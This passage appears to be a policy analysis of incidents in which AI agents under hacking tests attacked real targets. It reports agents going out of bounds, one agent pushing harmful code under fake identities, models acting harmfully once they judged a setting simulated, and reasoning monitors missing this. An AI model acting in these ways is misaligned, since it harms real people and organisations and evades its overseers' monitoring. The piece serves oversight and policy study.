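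UK AISI, a government tester, also had an incident. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models and deliberately gave them internet access. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

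| Incident | Was the model already released? | Could the early-access window have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10–13 July | The main model, no; GPT-5.6 Sol, yes | No; one had no planned release and the other was already on sale |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6, January | No; the finished model came out in February | Possibly, if the June order had existed |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Probably not, since Anthropic regularly runs these tests before release | Possibly, if the framework had been ready |
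| Anthropic, internal research model | No | Only if Anthropic had planned to release it |
| Meta, disclosed 5 August | Unclear, because the date of the test is not known | Unclear |
| UK AISI, 25–28 July | Yes, both models involved | No |

### Harm before the window opens

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, while the company was still training them. If OpenAI had planned to give the research model to trusted partners on 1 October, the early-access window would have opened on 1 September, seven weeks after the break-in and more than three months after that first unauthorized access.

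The June order lets a developer ask whether a model "under development" is covered, and officials could learn of a dangerous research model earlier that way. But a developer has little reason to ask if it never plans to release the model. European law may have the same gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage.

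Government testing during the exercise that went wrong might not have helped either. If the order had been in force in January, CAISI could have been testing its own copy of Opus 4.6 while Anthropic ran the exercise. CAISI would have learned about the model's abilities, but the order gives it no role in supervising a company's own tests.

All of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, which the framework is supposed to encourage. Testers weaken a model's safeguards and give it a target to attack, which makes a mistake in the setup much more dangerous. Each additional organisation that runs such tests, including a government one, needs secure computers and people watching the model as it works. UK AISI had no monitoring built for the evaluation that went wrong, and its general security alarms caught the activity on the fourth day.

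### Ability and behaviour

Officials cannot learn from a hacking score whether a model will attack a target without being asked. The Hugging Face break-in might even raise the model's score on a test of ability alone, because the agents found and used previously unknown flaws.

The models in Anthropic's first three cases used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, so a model does not need exceptional skill to cause this kind of harm. Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on UK AISI's hardest puzzles, twenty points below Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 was also well behind Mythos Preview on the simulated network. If the NSA set its threshold at Mythos Preview's level, neither Opus model would be covered.

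Models of similar ability can also behave differently. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic's internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack on its own, but this was partly luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode.

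The British incident also shows how easily a short test can miss bad behaviour. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If Sol's true rate is 1 in 35, a tester who gives it ten attempts has about a 25% chance of seeing the problem at least once. At Mythos 5's observed rate, the chance would be about 90%. These figures are rough because some agents reused accounts left by earlier agents, so the runs were not fully independent.

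Companies have found it hard to test for such behaviour. Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area, but it has since added one. But in the rebuilt incident, the newer models did harm only after their written reasoning had correctly called the setting a simulation. Nobody can be sure they would behave the same way on the real internet, and testing them there could hurt someone.

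Some precautions are simpler. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. UK AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary.

METR proposes a different check, in which companies keep a record of incidents and have independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. This would cover research models that are never put forward for release. It would also have suited OpenAI's case, because the company missed several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts. But investigations would usually begin after the first harm, so they would complement a release test rather than replace it.

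### Dangers other than hacking

Because the June order's threshold depends only on hacking ability, it could miss a model that is useful for making biological weapons. This gap may be small for general-purpose models, because the models best at hacking also tend to be among the best at science. It matters more for a specialised biology model, which might never come near the threshold.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that CAISI's separate agreements with developers cover more than hacking. For its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI also tested how readily the model answered sensitive biological questions, and found that it did so more often than the American models. It also tested whether an attacker could hijack the model through instructions hidden in emails or documents. But the biology test measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were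 correct. CAISI may run more demanding tests in private. The agreements are also voluntary, so this defense applies only to developers that have signed one and keep to it.

### What early access can still do

The June order is mainly meant to give defenders a head start on attackers, so it is a little unfair to judge the framework by accidents inside AI companies. The Hugging Face incident gives the order's aim some support. OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in a widely used software tool, which OpenAI reported to the maker. Defenders with early access could find such flaws deliberately. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for this purpose, though only after the break-in.

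Early access would have helped less in Anthropic's cases. A company can discover that its passwords are weak without a frontier model, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. UK AISI mostly advises businesses to take ordinary precautions, such as installing updates and limiting who can access what.

A developer can also use ability tests to judge how strong its own containment needs to be. OpenAI said it was tightening security on its research systems partly because of what its next model, Astra, could do. If government testers find that a model is better at hacking than its developer realised, the developer can secure its computers before running more tests. This only helps if the government sees the model early, because a developer that waits until the last 30 days before release will already have done most of its risky testing.

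### What the accord covers on paper

On paper, the September accord addresses all three gaps. Mascellino reported that its internal controls apply during training, cover alignment as well as ability, and extend to biological and chemical threats.

But no signatory could be confident of keeping its promise about unintended hacking. Less than three weeks before the signing, Anthropic reported that two of its newest models still took harmful actions in about 30% of attempts at the rebuilt exercise. The safeguards on Anthropic's released products would have blocked most of the earlier incidents, but the company, like other developers, turns them off when measuring hacking ability.

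The accord's internal checking team and board committee could help with failures like the one OpenAI described. One OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious it was. Someone with the authority to follow up the first report might have stopped the tests. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee, but such a committee is not enough if warnings don't reach it.

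Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A company could install either kind and say it had the controls the accord calls for.

The accord also covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models, so Irregular, whose test environments were involved in five of the incidents, has no obligations under it. Anthropic has since set its own requirements for outside firms that test its unreleased models without safeguards, but the other signatories have made no such commitment under the accord.
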